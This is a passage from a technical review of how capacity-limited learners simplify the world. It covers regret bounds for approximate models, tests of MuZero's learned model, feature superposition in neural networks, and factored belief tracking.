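The loss in an episode can't exceed 10, so a bound of 31.6 guarantees nothing. The simplified model has a much better guarantee for the first million episodes, but the exact model's guarantee eventually becomes better, because the simplified model can still lose up to 0.2 per episode however long it trains.

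The second form of the bound starts from the capacity limit. If the agent can acquire and retain only R units of information, let D(R) be the lowest distortion that any simplified environment of that size can reach. Then

regret ≤ √(Γ · K · R) + 2KH√D(R).

In the first form, a designer chooses an acceptable loss and gets the simplest model that meets it. In the second, the designer has a fixed limit on complexity and gets the best model within it. The exact learner in the table avoids a loss in every episode by learning for longer, but an agent too small to hold the exact model can't do this.

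Arumugam and Van Roy also consider a measure of distortion that compares only the values of actions under optimal behaviour. For environments with finitely many states, the bound for learning an exact model then grows with the square root of the number of states instead of the number itself. An agent that needs just the best policy can leave out details that matter only to other policies.

These guarantees assume that a finite Γ exists, which Arumugam and Van Roy leave to future work to prove. The capacity limit also applies only to the model the agent aims to learn, not to the procedure that finds it. Before every episode, the agent has to compress its full distribution over possible environments, which may take far more memory than the model it ends up with. Marzen and Crutchfield's method for compressing predictive states had the same drawback. Arumugam and Van Roy leave open how to carry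 out their procedure in large environments.

### What MuZero's model can evaluate

A model chosen for its usefulness in one task may fail when the task changes, as happened to the robot at Home when its rewards moved to East. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues for accepting that risk. In its example from network control, a model that predicts users' positions accurately but misses delays in the network is of little use, while one that predicts service quality and energy cost may be useful without being a full simulator. The best evidence on how far such models generalize comes from MuZero, a DeepMind system that reached superhuman play in Go, chess and shogi by planning with a model it had learned.

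MuZero converts the current state into a list of numbers, called a latent state. For each candidate action, its model calculates the next latent state and predicts the reward. From any latent state, the system also predicts the value and the moves it is likely to choose. Training compares these predictions with the rewards that followed and with the results of MuZero's own search. It does not require the model to reproduce the next observation. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) interprets this training as a form of value equivalence. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes such a model as correct about values even where it is wrong about observations.

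In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues tested whether MuZero's learned model predicts values correctly. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole, 30 on Lunar Lander, where the agent lands a spacecraft, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They then compared the rewards each model predicted for a series of actions with the rewards the environment gave.

For the agents' own behaviour, the models' predictions were almost perfect one or two steps ahead, but the error grew steadily up to the longest horizon used in training (ten steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, five in Breakout). So the models were not fully value equivalent even for the policy that had produced their data.

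The models did worse on unfamiliar behaviour. He and colleagues tested every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four in the other two games. In all three, the less likely the agent was to take a sequence, the larger the error in its predicted value. They also saved each agent at many points in training and used the model from one point to evaluate the policy from another. Each model was most accurate for the policy saved at the same point. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors about the better policies the agent learned later, so searching with an early model would be a poor way to discover those policies.

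A planning experiment confirmed this. MuZero normally guides its search with a policy prior, a network that suggests promising moves. He et al. removed the prior and, to isolate the model's contribution, replaced the learned value estimates with random play inside the model. In Cart Pole, this search worked to some extent but did much worse than the same search with the true dynamics. In Lunar Lander and Breakout, it failed completely. When they restored the prior, planning improved on the prior's own suggestions in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, though by much less than with the true dynamics, but not in Breakout. The prior seems to help partly by keeping the search among familiar moves, where the model is more accurate.

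The models had trouble with new policies even though the goal stayed the same. A new goal would usually call for new policies too, so the models might also have trouble with new goals, but He and colleagues never changed the rewards to test this. They also didn't vary the size of the networks, and the errors follow the training data so closely that the main cause may be missing experience. A larger MuZero trained on the same data might have had the same weakness. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* still bases its warning that MuZero's model may be less reliable for very different policies on this study.

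### When the training objective is at fault

More capacity also won't help if the training objective favors the wrong model. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) proves that MuZero's objective can do this when the learned model is stochastic.

Suppose an action leads to a state worth 10 with probability 0.6 and to a state worth 0 otherwise, so its average value is 6. In simplified form, training draws a next state from the model and takes the squared difference between its value and that of the state that occurred. A model with the correct probabilities draws the wrong state 48% of the time, for an average error of 48. A model that always predicts the state worth 10 is wrong 40% of the time, for an average error of 40. The second model therefore has the lower training error, even though it overestimates the action's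 value by 4.

Voelcker and colleagues correct this by subtracting the variance of the model's own predictions, which the learner can estimate by drawing several samples. The correct model's variance is 24, so its score falls to 24. The other model always makes the same prediction, so its variance is zero and its score stays at 40.

A deterministic model can avoid the problem in another way, by sending the action to a single latent state worth 6. This state need not correspond to any real state, and the model's average error is also 24. Voelcker and colleagues prove that a deterministic model can be enough for correct values one step ahead, even in a random environment. A small planner can therefore avoid using capacity to represent several outcomes and their probabilities. But in their experiments, stochastic models still performed better in some environments.

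The flaw doesn't explain the errors that He and colleagues found, because their environments and models were both deterministic. Voelcker and colleagues show that the objective favours correct values in that case.

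## Storing and computing more features than there are dimensions

A network that models a scene or a sentence has to keep many properties available at once, and a layer holds them in its activations. A layer can store more properties than it has units if some errors are acceptable. If each property needed its own unit, a layer with 1,000 units could store only 1,000 properties.

A layer's activations are a point in a space with one dimension for each unit. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents as a direction in this space, so the activations move further in that direction when the property is stronger. A later layer can read two features separately if their directions are at right angles, but a space can have only as many directions at right angles to each other as it has dimensions. Superposition means representing more features than there are dimensions, by using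 directions that are not all at right angles. This causes interference, which is the error in reading one feature that comes from other features whose directions are not at right angles to its own.

### Two features in one dimension

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest possible case, in which two independent features, f₁ and f₂, share one unit. Each feature is 1 (present) with probability p and 0 (absent) otherwise. The unit's activation is h = f₁ − f₂.

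The readout uses a rectified linear unit (ReLU), an activation function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0. ReLU(h) is the reading of the first feature, and ReLU(−h) is the reading of the second.

| Features present | Activation h | Reading of the first | Reading of the second | Frequency if p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 81% |
| First only | 1 | 1 | 0 | 9% |
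| Second only | −1 | 0 | 1 | 9% |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1% |

The readings are wrong only when both features are present. Each feature's average squared error is therefore p², while its variance is p(1 − p), so the readout leaves p/(1 − p) of the variance unexplained. This fraction is 11% at p = 0.1 and 1% at p = 0.01, and approaches zero as the features become rarer.

A linear readout, which can only multiply h by one number and add another, does much worse. Half of the variance in h comes from the other feature, so a linear readout can explain at most half of either feature's variance, however rare the features are. At p = 0.1, the best linear estimate of the first feature is 0.6 when only that feature is present, 0.1 when neither is, and −0.4 when only the second is.

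Instead of sharing the unit, the network could store one feature exactly and always read the other as absent. The total squared error would then be p, compared with 2p² for the shared unit. At p = 0.1, the errors are 0.1 and 0.02. Sharing gives a lower error whenever p is below 1/2.

The shared unit merges two situations, "both" and "neither", that call for opposite answers about each feature. This adds little error because "both" is rare. The same was true of merging a rare situation with a common one in the earlier example with three situations and two memory states.

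The limit here comes partly from the readout. If h were f₁ + 2f₂, it would take a different value in each of the four cases, and a sufficiently flexible readout could recover both features perfectly. A single ReLU couldn't recover f₁, because f₁ is present when h is 1 or 3 and absent when h is 0 or 2. A limit on width therefore matters mainly when combined with finite precision in the activations and a limit on how much the next layer can compute from them.

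### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that training can produce this kind of sharing. Their network receives a list x of features, each of which is 0 with a set probability, called its sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. It compresses the list into a smaller number of dimensions and then tries to restore it. If wᵢ is the direction of feature i, the compressed activations are h = Σ xⱼwⱼ, and the restored value of feature i is

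ReLU(wᵢ · h + bᵢ),

where bᵢ is an adjustable constant called a bias. The loss is the average squared difference between the original and restored values, with more weight on the more important features. Written out, wᵢ · h is

|wᵢ|² xᵢ + Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ) xⱼ,

where the sum covers all the other features. The first term is the signal and the second is the interference.

Elhage and colleagues trained the network to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions. When the features were always present, it gave the two most important ones directions at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, it stored the four most important features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions, and dropped the fifth. At 90%, it kept all five, pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon.

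Suppose all five directions have length 1 and only one feature is present, with value 1. Before any bias or ReLU, the reading is 1 for that feature, 0.31 for each of its two neighbours in the pentagon, and −0.81 for each of the two features on the far side. The ReLU sets the negative readings to 0. A bias of −0.31 would remove the neighbours' false readings too, but would also lower the true one to 0.69.

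If two features from opposite sides are both present with value 1, each reading falls to 0.19 even without a bias. At 90% sparsity, a feature that is present is the only one present about 66% of the time, but at 80% this falls to 41%. Sparser features can therefore share space with less error.

Some interference between features is impossible to undo. If three features point in directions 120 degrees apart in a plane, a ReLU readout recovers any one of them perfectly when it occurs alone. But when all three are present with equal strength, their directions cancel and the activations are the same as when none is present, so no readout can distinguish the two cases.

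### How much of a dimension a feature gets

Between a dimension of its own and no representation at all, a feature can have a fraction of a dimension. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, define the capacity of feature i as

Cᵢ = (wᵢ · wᵢ)² / Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²,

where the sum now includes feature i itself. Capacity is 1 if the feature's direction is at right angles to all the others, and falls as the overlaps grow. Scherlis and colleagues set it to 0 for a dropped feature. They prove that the capacities of all features can't add up to more than the number of dimensions.

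In the pentagon, each direction has a squared overlap of 1 with itself, 0.095 with each neighbour and 0.655 with each of the two directions on the far side. These add up to 2.5, so each feature has a capacity of 1/2.5 = 0.4, and the five capacities add up to 2, the full width. When two features point in opposite directions along one dimension, each has a capacity of 0.5.

For independent features with equal variance, capacity is the share of a feature's variance that a linear readout along its own direction explains. Two features with opposite directions each have a capacity of 0.5, which is the limit of one half from the two-feature case. A ReLU readout recovered far more than half there, so capacity measures how crowded the directions are, not how accurately a network can read them.

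Training has to divide a fixed amount of capacity among the features. A feature's marginal benefit is how much the loss would fall if the feature got a little more capacity. At the optimum, all features with partial capacity have the same marginal benefit, because otherwise moving capacity from one to another would reduce the loss. A feature with a full dimension may have a higher marginal benefit, because it can't use any more capacity. A feature gets no capacity if even the first bit would reduce the loss more elsewhere.

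Sharing also requires diminishing returns to capacity. If each addition of capacity to a feature helps more than the last, the network does best by representing some features fully and dropping the others.

Scherlis and colleagues calculate the division for a network that has to output the sum of vᵢxᵢ², where vᵢ is the importance of feature i. The network has fewer neurons than features, and each neuron squares a weighted sum of its inputs. The features are independent, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and k is the average of xᵢ⁴, called the kurtosis. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3, and sparse features usually have more. For example, a feature that is zero ten times in eleven and otherwise takes a positive or negative value of fixed size has a kurtosis of 11. If k is above 3, the optimal capacity is

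Cᵢ = (k − 1)/(k − 3) · vᵢ/λ − 2/(k − 3),

cut off at 0 and 1. The number λ is a threshold that makes the capacities add up to the number of dimensions. A feature gets a full dimension if its importance is above λ and nothing if its importance is below 2λ/(k − 1).

Here is the result for four invented features with importances of 5, 2, 1 and 0.2:

| Kurtosis | Dimensions | Importance 5 | Importance 2 | Importance 1 | Importance 0.2 |
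|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or less | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 11 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 101 | 2 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.05 |

With two dimensions and a kurtosis of 11, the second and third features share a dimension, and the fourth is below the threshold of 0.5. In the last row, the features are sparse enough to lower the threshold to 0.06, so even the least important feature gets a little space.

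The rule predicts that a narrow network drops the features that do least to reduce its training loss, which may not be the ones a person would consider least important. Representing a rare feature usually reduces the loss less, which favours dropping it, but a rare feature also causes less interference, which favours keeping it in a direction that overlaps with those of other features.

The exact thresholds depend on the neurons squaring their input and on the features being independent. Scherlis and colleagues found the same three regimes in networks they trained with other activation functions. They also proved that when the directions use all the available capacity, they fall into blocks at right angles to one another, so features interfere only within their own block. Orthogonal subspaces like these could also represent different parts of the world.

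### Features that occur together

The models described so far mostly treat features as independent, which makes every overlap between features a source of error. But in real text, "December" and "Christmas" often appear together, so evidence of one is also evidence of the other.

Suppose a single unit stores the sum of two features with equal variance and a correlation of ρ. A linear readout then explains (1 + ρ)/2 of each feature's variance. This is 50% for independent features, as before, but 90% if the correlation is 0.8. The unit loses the difference between the features, so if they represent December and Christmas, its value is the same whether only December or only Christmas is present.

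Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, tested this on real text with a method they call Bag-of-Words Superposition, or BOWS. They divided Wikipedia articles into about 1.8 million chunks and recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each. They trained networks like the one in Elhage and colleagues' study to compress and restore these lists. The features are known in advance, as in a toy model, but their correlations come from real language.

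In networks with only 200 dimensions, related words formed clusters, such as sports, verbs and proper names. The clusters were weaker at 800 dimensions. In a network with 1,000 dimensions, the directions for the twelve months formed a circle in calendar order, and seasonal words pointed towards the months in which they tend to occur. The direction for "December" therefore helped the network reconstruct "Christmas". If the features had been independent, training would have favoured directions that overlap as little as possible.

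Prieto and colleagues also used twelve artificial features whose correlations form a cycle. With fewer than six dimensions, the network arranged the features in a circle. With six to ten, it switched to placing them in pairs with opposite directions and used the ReLU to remove interference. With twelve, it gave each feature its own dimension. The circle is therefore an effect of the capacity limit. A wide enough network can reconstruct the features without representing how they are related.

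Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, also encouraged the clusters. To filter out interference, a network needs a direction of length about 1 for every feature, so 10,000 features require a total squared length of about 10,000. If the network instead projects the features onto the 1,000 dimensions that capture most of their joint variation, the total is only 1,000.

### What a wider network gains

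In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) studied how the loss falls as a network gets wider. They used a version of Elhage and colleagues' network in which some features occur more often than others. Depending on the weight decay, networks of the same width either dropped most features or kept nearly all of them by letting them overlap. High weight decay made the networks drop features, whereas in Prieto and colleagues' experiments it encouraged overlap. This is probably because Liu and colleagues' features occur independently, so they can't help to restore one another.

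If a network of width m keeps only the m most common features, its loss is proportional to the total frequency of the others. Suppose the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i^α. If there are infinitely many features and α is above 1, the loss is proportional to 1/m^(α − 1). At α = 1.2, doubling the width reduces the loss by only 13%.

If the network stores all the features in overlapping directions, the loss comes from interference between them. When many directions spread out evenly in m dimensions, the average squared overlap between two of them is about 1/m. The loss is therefore roughly proportional to 1/m, and doubling the width roughly halves it. Liu and colleagues found this pattern for a wide range of distributions of feature frequency, although it changed when the frequencies fell off very steeply. At the same width, networks with more superposition also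 had lower losses.

Liu and colleagues then examined four families of language models with between about 100 million and 70 billion parameters, treating each token as a feature. The last step of a language model compares the final activations with one direction for every token in its vocabulary. The average squared overlap between these directions fell roughly as 1/m, where m is the model's width. After subtracting a part of the loss that doesn't depend on size, they found that the rest was proportional to 1/m^0.91, with an uncertainty of 0.04 in the exponent. Doubling the width therefore removes about 47% of this remaining loss.

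Dropping rare tokens would give a much smaller improvement. Token frequencies follow the formula above with α close to 1, so in a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, those outside the most common 1,000 would make up about 34% of the text, and those outside the most common 2,000 about 28%. If a model of width m kept only the m most common tokens, doubling its width from 1,000 to 2,000 would reduce the share of text it ignored by less than a fifth.

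The match with 1/m suggests that interference causes the loss, but doesn't establish it. Wider models usually also have more layers, and Liu and colleagues can only conjecture how much of the loss comes from depth. They also cite another theory, which predicts 1/m because many parts of a network perform the same task and their independent errors average out, though they think it applies mainly to networks with more parameters than necessary. A better test would hold the number of layers fixed and change the overlaps directly.

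### Why computing takes more width than storing

Most layers preserve features and also compute new ones, such as "it is raining and it is Saturday" from separate features for the rain and the day. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) shows that computing new features takes far more width than storing the results.

Suppose a network has to compute a million features, each present when two particular input features are both present. If at most two of the million are ever present at once, recording which two takes only about 39 bits. The number of dimensions needed to store m′ sparse features grows in proportion to log m′, so raising m′ from a million to a billion requires only 50% more dimensions.

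To compute the features, the network must also specify in its weights which pair of inputs each output depends on. Adler and Shavit count at least m′! ways to assign pairs to m′ outputs, where m′! is the product of all whole numbers up to m′. A network design that can handle any of these assignments needs different parameters for each, so the parameters must contain at least log₂(m′!) bits. For a million outputs, that is about 18.5 million bits.

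A layer with n units that connects to another layer with n units has n² weights. If each weight holds a fixed number of bits and the network has a fixed number of layers, n² must grow at least in proportion to m′ log m′, and the width at least in proportion to

√(m′ log m′).

If all 18.5 million bits had to fit in one such set of connections with 8-bit weights, n would be at least 1,520. At that width, the network would still compute over 600 features per unit. Raising the number of outputs from a million to a billion would multiply the required width by about 39.

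The bound is lower if the network may list its outputs in any order. With 10,000 inputs, there are about 50 million possible pairs, and choosing a million of them takes at least 5.6 million bits. The argument also holds if the network makes some errors, as long as it gets most of the relevant inputs right.

Adler and Shavit also construct a network that comes close to the limit, with a width proportional to √m′ · log m′. Where each input affects only a few outputs, the construction assigns each output a random group of units, and a unit can belong to many groups. An output's two inputs both feed into its group, and a bias of −1 cancels the effect of one input alone, so the units respond only when both are present. Averaging over the group reduces interference from overlapping groups. A threshold removes the rest at each stage, so the network can repeat the process without accumulating errors.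 Adler and Shavit report that a later study found this technique in small networks after ordinary training.

Adler and Shavit's lower bound applies to a design that can be set to compute any list of pairs, so some individual tasks can need fewer neurons. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) shows that a network can compute all pairwise combinations of m features with a number of neurons that grows only slightly faster than m^(2/3), even when the inputs are already in superposition. This is fewer than Adler and Shavit's formula would suggest for about m²/2 outputs, but the task is always the same, so the weights don't have to specify which pairs to compute.

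These results describe growth rates and may have little bearing on networks of practical size. Shi and colleagues calculate that for one of Hänni and colleagues' constructions, in which each input has its own dimension, the growth factor alone is about 25 billion for a million features. It is more useful for real networks to know that activations and parameters limit different things. Activations only have to identify the features that are currently present, while parameters have to hold all the rules that connect features, as well as any facts the network has memorised.

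### Whether small networks learn to do it

A mathematical construction shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. Researchers have tried to settle whether training does by studying a small network that seemed to compute 100 functions with only 50 neurons.

The network, from *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), receives 100 sparse features and has to output x + ReLU(x) for each one. A direct path, called a residual connection, copies the input x to the output, so the 50 neurons only have to supply the ReLU part. If each neuron handled one feature perfectly and no neuron handled the other 50, the average squared error would be 0.083, in units that adjust for sparsity. The trained network did better, apparently because the features shared neurons. But the solution seemed to depend less on sparsity than superposition should, so the paper already expressed some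 doubt and called the effect "compressed computation" instead of computation in superposition.

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, attributed the advantage to how the network stored the features. It first spread the 100 features across 1,000 dimensions, using random directions that were only approximately at right angles, so each feature contained traces of the others when the network read it back. The neurons could therefore reduce the error by correcting this leakage, without computing more than 50 ReLUs.

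To test this, Bhagat and colleagues rewrote the task so that they could adjust the leakage directly. The advantage grew with the leakage up to a point, and without leakage it disappeared. When they took a network that had learned to beat the baseline with leakage and continued training it without leakage, it lost its advantage immediately. Shi and colleagues note that the curves come from single runs without error bars, but the control is convincing, because removing the supposed side effect removed the whole advantage.

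In *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then removed the leakage and changed how training measures error. With squared error, the network still computed half the features perfectly and ignored the rest. When they used the fourth power of the error, it computed all 100 about equally well. Its fourth-power loss was about 28 times lower than that of a network that computes only half of them.

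An invented example shows why the power of the error used in the loss could matter. Suppose a network can either have an error of 0 on one feature and 1 on another, or an error of 0.75 on both. The average squared error is 0.5 in the first case and 0.56 in the second, so squared error favours dropping a feature. The averages of the fourth powers are 0.5 and 0.32, so the fourth power favours sharing. In the experiments, every power tested above 2, from 2.5 to 8, led to sharing.

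Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also found that each feature activates its own combination of five to seven neurons, and that each neuron belongs to the combinations of 10 to 12 features. When they moved one feature's activation values to another feature's neurons, the second feature's output became the largest for every pair they tested. A simplified network with the same combinations and only three adjustable numbers had a 13% higher loss than the original.

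This is good evidence that training can produce computation in superposition. But it comes from one task, and Stefan Heimersheim is an author of all three papers, so independent replication would help. The outputs are also systematically too small, with an average slope of about 0.81 instead of the correct 1. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim explain this as a way of reducing leakage into the many absent features.

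The experiments don't establish whether dropping half the features is the constrained optimum under squared error or only the solution that training reaches. They also don't show what happens in language models, which are trained on average surprise instead of either measure. *Compressed Computation (2025)*, a study of networks that compute pairwise combinations of features, adds that the computation in earlier toy models was mostly trivial. A network that has to combine features in several steps may reach a different kind of solution.

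### What a narrow network keeps of the ideal structure

Suppose an ideal predictor would track 100 facts exactly, and a learner has a layer of 50 units. The obvious simplification is to keep 50 facts and drop the rest. Superposition lets the learner keep all 100 instead, with some error in each. The two versions of the ReLU network had the same width, but one learned the first kind of solution and the other learned the second. So a width limit alone doesn't determine whether a learner loses whole features or only accuracy.

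Elhage and colleagues suggest that real networks may be "noisily simulating larger, highly sparse networks". If so, someone inspecting a narrow network might find inexact traces of almost every part of the ideal structure. Finding a feature would be weak evidence that the network can use it reliably in all circumstances.

A network that drops a feature fails whenever that feature matters, while a network with superposition can handle each feature well in ordinary cases but fail on unusual inputs where several overlapping features are present at once. In the two-feature case, it fails only when both occur together. If both became common, the same representation would do badly, even though neither feature was new.

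An attacker can create such combinations deliberately. Shi and colleagues report that as superposition formed in Elhage and colleagues' toy model, small changes to the input became more than three times as harmful. Each change activated many overlapping features slightly, and their effects added up at one output. In another toy model that Shi and colleagues describe, all 1,000 attacks failed once the network was wide enough to give every class its own dimension. These controlled examples show that superposition can make a network vulnerable to attack, but not how much of large networks' vulnerability comes from it.

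### When nobody has listed the features

In all of these toy models, researchers choose the features and then check how the network stores them. In a trained network, they have to infer the features from its activations, so a claim that it represents more features than dimensions may depend on what they count as a feature. Elhage and colleagues' working definition of a feature is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, though they admit that this is slightly circular.

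The most obvious evidence of superposition is that many neurons respond to several unrelated properties, but this can also happen without superposition. If two features lie at right angles and their directions are rotated by 45 degrees from the axes of two neurons, each neuron responds to both features, even though the features don't interfere and there are no more features than dimensions.

Researchers often look for features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild activations from a few directions at a time, chosen from a large dictionary. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, use one to estimate how many features a layer represents. They calculate each dictionary feature's share pᵢ of the total activity and then the effective number of features,

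F = e^H, where H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

Five equally active features give F = 5. If one feature accounts for 60% of the activity and the other four for 10% each, F is 3.4. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives the degree of superposition, which for two neurons is 2.5 in the first case and 1.7 in the second. Bereska and colleagues describe any value above 1 as lossy compression, because there are too few neurons for each effective feature to have its own.

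F depends only on how evenly the activity is spread across the dictionary, unlike the rate in rate-distortion theory, which counts the bits that activations carry about an input. In toy models with known features, the measure had a correlation of 0.94 with the true degree of superposition. For real networks, its accuracy depends on whether the autoencoder has found the right features.

Being able to read a feature from a network's activations doesn't establish that the network computes it for a purpose or uses it later. Shi and colleagues cite a study in which autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored nearly as well on several standard tests as fully trained ones. They also describe a result by Hänni and colleagues that a suitable random network already makes every pairwise combination of its inputs readable. A stronger test is to change the feature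 and check whether the network's behaviour changes as predicted, as Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim did in their small network.

If superposition makes networks vulnerable to attacks, training them to resist attacks should reduce superposition. Bereska and colleagues found that this training reduced the effective number of features when the task was hard or the network was small, but could increase it when the task was simple and the network had capacity to spare. This account of vulnerability may be wrong, or the autoencoder used to count the features may be counting something other than the ones that interfere.

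The objection is weaker at the output of a language model, where the vocabulary lists the features in advance. Liu and colleagues point out that these models have to distinguish more than 50,000 tokens with at most a few thousand dimensions, so most of the token directions can't be at right angles to one another. Inside the network there is no such list, and any count of features per neuron depends partly on the method used to find them.

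## Tracking the parts of the world separately

The toy networks in the previous section received every feature as an input. A predictor also has to hold beliefs about things it can't observe, and a belief takes more room than a fact because it has to cover every possibility. Suppose a factory has N machines, each of which is idle, running or broken, and an observer sees only a log of their output. A belief about the whole factory assigns a probability to each of the 3^N combinations of states, which takes 3^N − 1 free numbers because the probabilities sum to 1. Keeping a separate belief about each machine takes two numbers per machine, or 2N in total.

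| Machines | Numbers in a joint belief | Numbers in separate beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4 |
| 5 | 242 | 10 |
| 10 | 59,048 | 20 |
| 20 | About 3.5 billion | 40 |

A factored representation keeps only a separate belief about each part. It leaves out the correlations between parts, such as the saw usually being idle when the press is broken.

### When separate beliefs lose nothing

If the machines are independent given everything the observer has seen, the joint belief is the product of the separate beliefs. For example, if the press has a 0.2 chance of being broken and the saw a 0.1 chance, the chance that both are broken is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. The observer can therefore calculate the whole joint belief from the separate ones.

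This has to remain true after every new observation. Let pᵢ be the belief that the press is in state i, and qⱼ the belief that the saw is in state j. Suppose that the chance of seeing a particular log entry while the press moves from i to i′ and the saw from j to j′ is always A(i, i′) · B(j, j′), where A concerns only the press and B only the saw. After that entry, the new belief in the pair (i′, j′) is proportional to

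Σ pᵢ qⱼ A(i, i′) B(j, j′) = [Σ pᵢ A(i, i′)] · [Σ qⱼ B(j, j′)],

which is again a product. The observer can update the two beliefs side by side and never needs the joint one.

Machines can influence each other and still meet this condition, as long as the influence passes through something the observer sees. For example, if the press stamps a code that sets the saw's speed, an observer who reads the code knows the speed.

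An observation can also correlate parts that don't influence each other. Suppose someone tosses two fair coins out of sight and announces only that they match. The correct joint belief gives a probability of 1/2 to two heads and 1/2 to two tails. The separate beliefs are still 1/2 for each coin, and multiplying them gives 1/4 to each of the four combinations. The relative entropy between the joint belief and this product is 1 bit, which is the amount of information in the announcement. If the first coin then turns out to be heads, the joint belief implies that the second is also heads, while the separate belief still gives that a probability of 1/2.

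In general, the loss is the relative entropy between the joint belief and the product of the separate beliefs, known as the total correlation. No other set of separate beliefs comes closer to the joint belief by this measure. The loss is small when the correlations are weak. It is 0.53 bits if the announcement is right 90% of the time, but only 0.03 bits if it is right 60% of the time.

### Why the errors need not pile up

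A predictor that drops the correlations at every step makes a new error each time, but Boyen and Koller (1998) proved in *Tractable Inference for Complex Stochastic Processes* that these errors need not accumulate until its beliefs are useless. In their method, a program starts each step with separate beliefs about groups of variables. It uses the exact rules of the process to move these beliefs forward and take in the new observation. This update usually correlates the groups, so the program then discards the correlations and keeps only the new separate beliefs.

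The errors fade because the process is random. Suppose each of the two matching coins now turns over independently with probability 0.1 at every step. After one step, the chance that they still match is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, so the correlation missing from the separate beliefs amounts to only 0.32 bits. It falls to 0.12 bits after two steps and 0.05 after three, so an observer who forgot that the coins matched soon knows almost as much as one who remembered.

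Boyen and Koller measure this forgetting by a mixing rate γ. For any two starting states, they compare the probabilities of the possible next states and add up the overlap. The smallest such overlap is γ. A single coin that shows heads will next show heads with probability 0.9 and tails with probability 0.1, and the reverse holds if it shows tails. The overlap is 0.1 for heads and 0.1 for tails, so γ = 0.2. Each step multiplies the relative entropy between the true belief and the approximate one by at most 1 − γ, and observations don't increase it on average. If dropping the correlations adds at most ε each time, the expected total error never exceeds

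ε + (1 − γ)ε + (1 − γ)²ε + … = ε/γ,

which is 5ε for the coins, however long the process runs.

With many parts, the overlap for the whole system can be tiny. A set of twenty coins that starts as all heads and one that starts as all tails are very unlikely to reach the same arrangement in one step, and γ for the set is at most about 0.0001. But Boyen and Koller prove that the rate of 0.2 still applies if the approximate belief treats the coins as independent, even if they are correlated in the true belief. Tracking the coins separately therefore gives a much better guarantee against lasting errors than an arbitrary approximation. If the parts interact, the rate falls to (γ/r)^q, where each part depends on at most r parts and influences at most q. With γ = 0.2 and r = q = 2, the upper bound on the error rises from 5ε to 100ε.

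The guarantee covers only the average error, so an unlikely run of observations can leave the beliefs badly wrong for a while. It also depends on randomness. Coins that never turn over have a mixing rate of zero, and an observer who forgets that they match permanently loses that bit. A low bound on the error also requires a small ε, so Boyen and Koller advise against separating variables that are highly correlated.

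They tested the method on a model of freeway traffic with ten variables. Splitting these into two weakly connected groups of five made the calculation 15 times faster, with an average error of 0.0009 bits. A finer split into four groups raised the error to 0.02 bits, and three groups chosen without regard to the connections raised it to 0.19 bits, about 200 times the error of the two-group split. The theorem gave almost no assurance here, because its bound on the total error for the best split was 25 million times the error of a single step.

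Factoring can be partial. In a model of a water purification plant, Boyen and Koller let neighbouring groups share some variables, which preserved part of the correlation between them. This cut the average error to a quarter, but reduced the speedup over the exact calculation from 31 times to 13 times.

### Five hidden factors behind 432 tokens

Boyen and Koller chose the groups for their program, but a network has to discover any parts from its training data. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (*Transformers learn factored representations*, 2026) tested whether small versions of the transformer, the kind of network used in current language models, do this. They generated the training data from five independent hidden processes, which they call factors.

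Three of the factors were versions of mess3, the three-state process mentioned earlier, which produces one of three symbols at every step. The other two produce one of four symbols. They have no finite set of hidden states, but for each, two free numbers summarise everything in its past that helps predict its future. Each combination of five symbols, one from each factor, became a single token, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 432 tokens. The network received only arbitrary token numbers, with no sign that each stood for five symbols.

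A joint representation of the five factors varies in 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, and a factored one varies in 10. To tell which the network had learned, Shai and colleagues counted the dimensions needed to account for 95% of the variance in its activations. By this measure, the exact joint beliefs would need 135 dimensions and the factored beliefs would need 10. The network started at about 100 because its random initial weights spread the activations widely. The number dropped sharply early in training and settled at 11.

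A linear readout of the activations recovered the correct beliefs about all five factors. Shai and colleagues then varied one factor at a time, holding the symbols of the other four fixed, to find the directions in which the activations changed with each factor. At the start of training, these directions overlapped heavily. By the end, the dimensions of the five sets added up to 14, but together the sets spanned only 12, so they were nearly, but not exactly, at right angles to one another.

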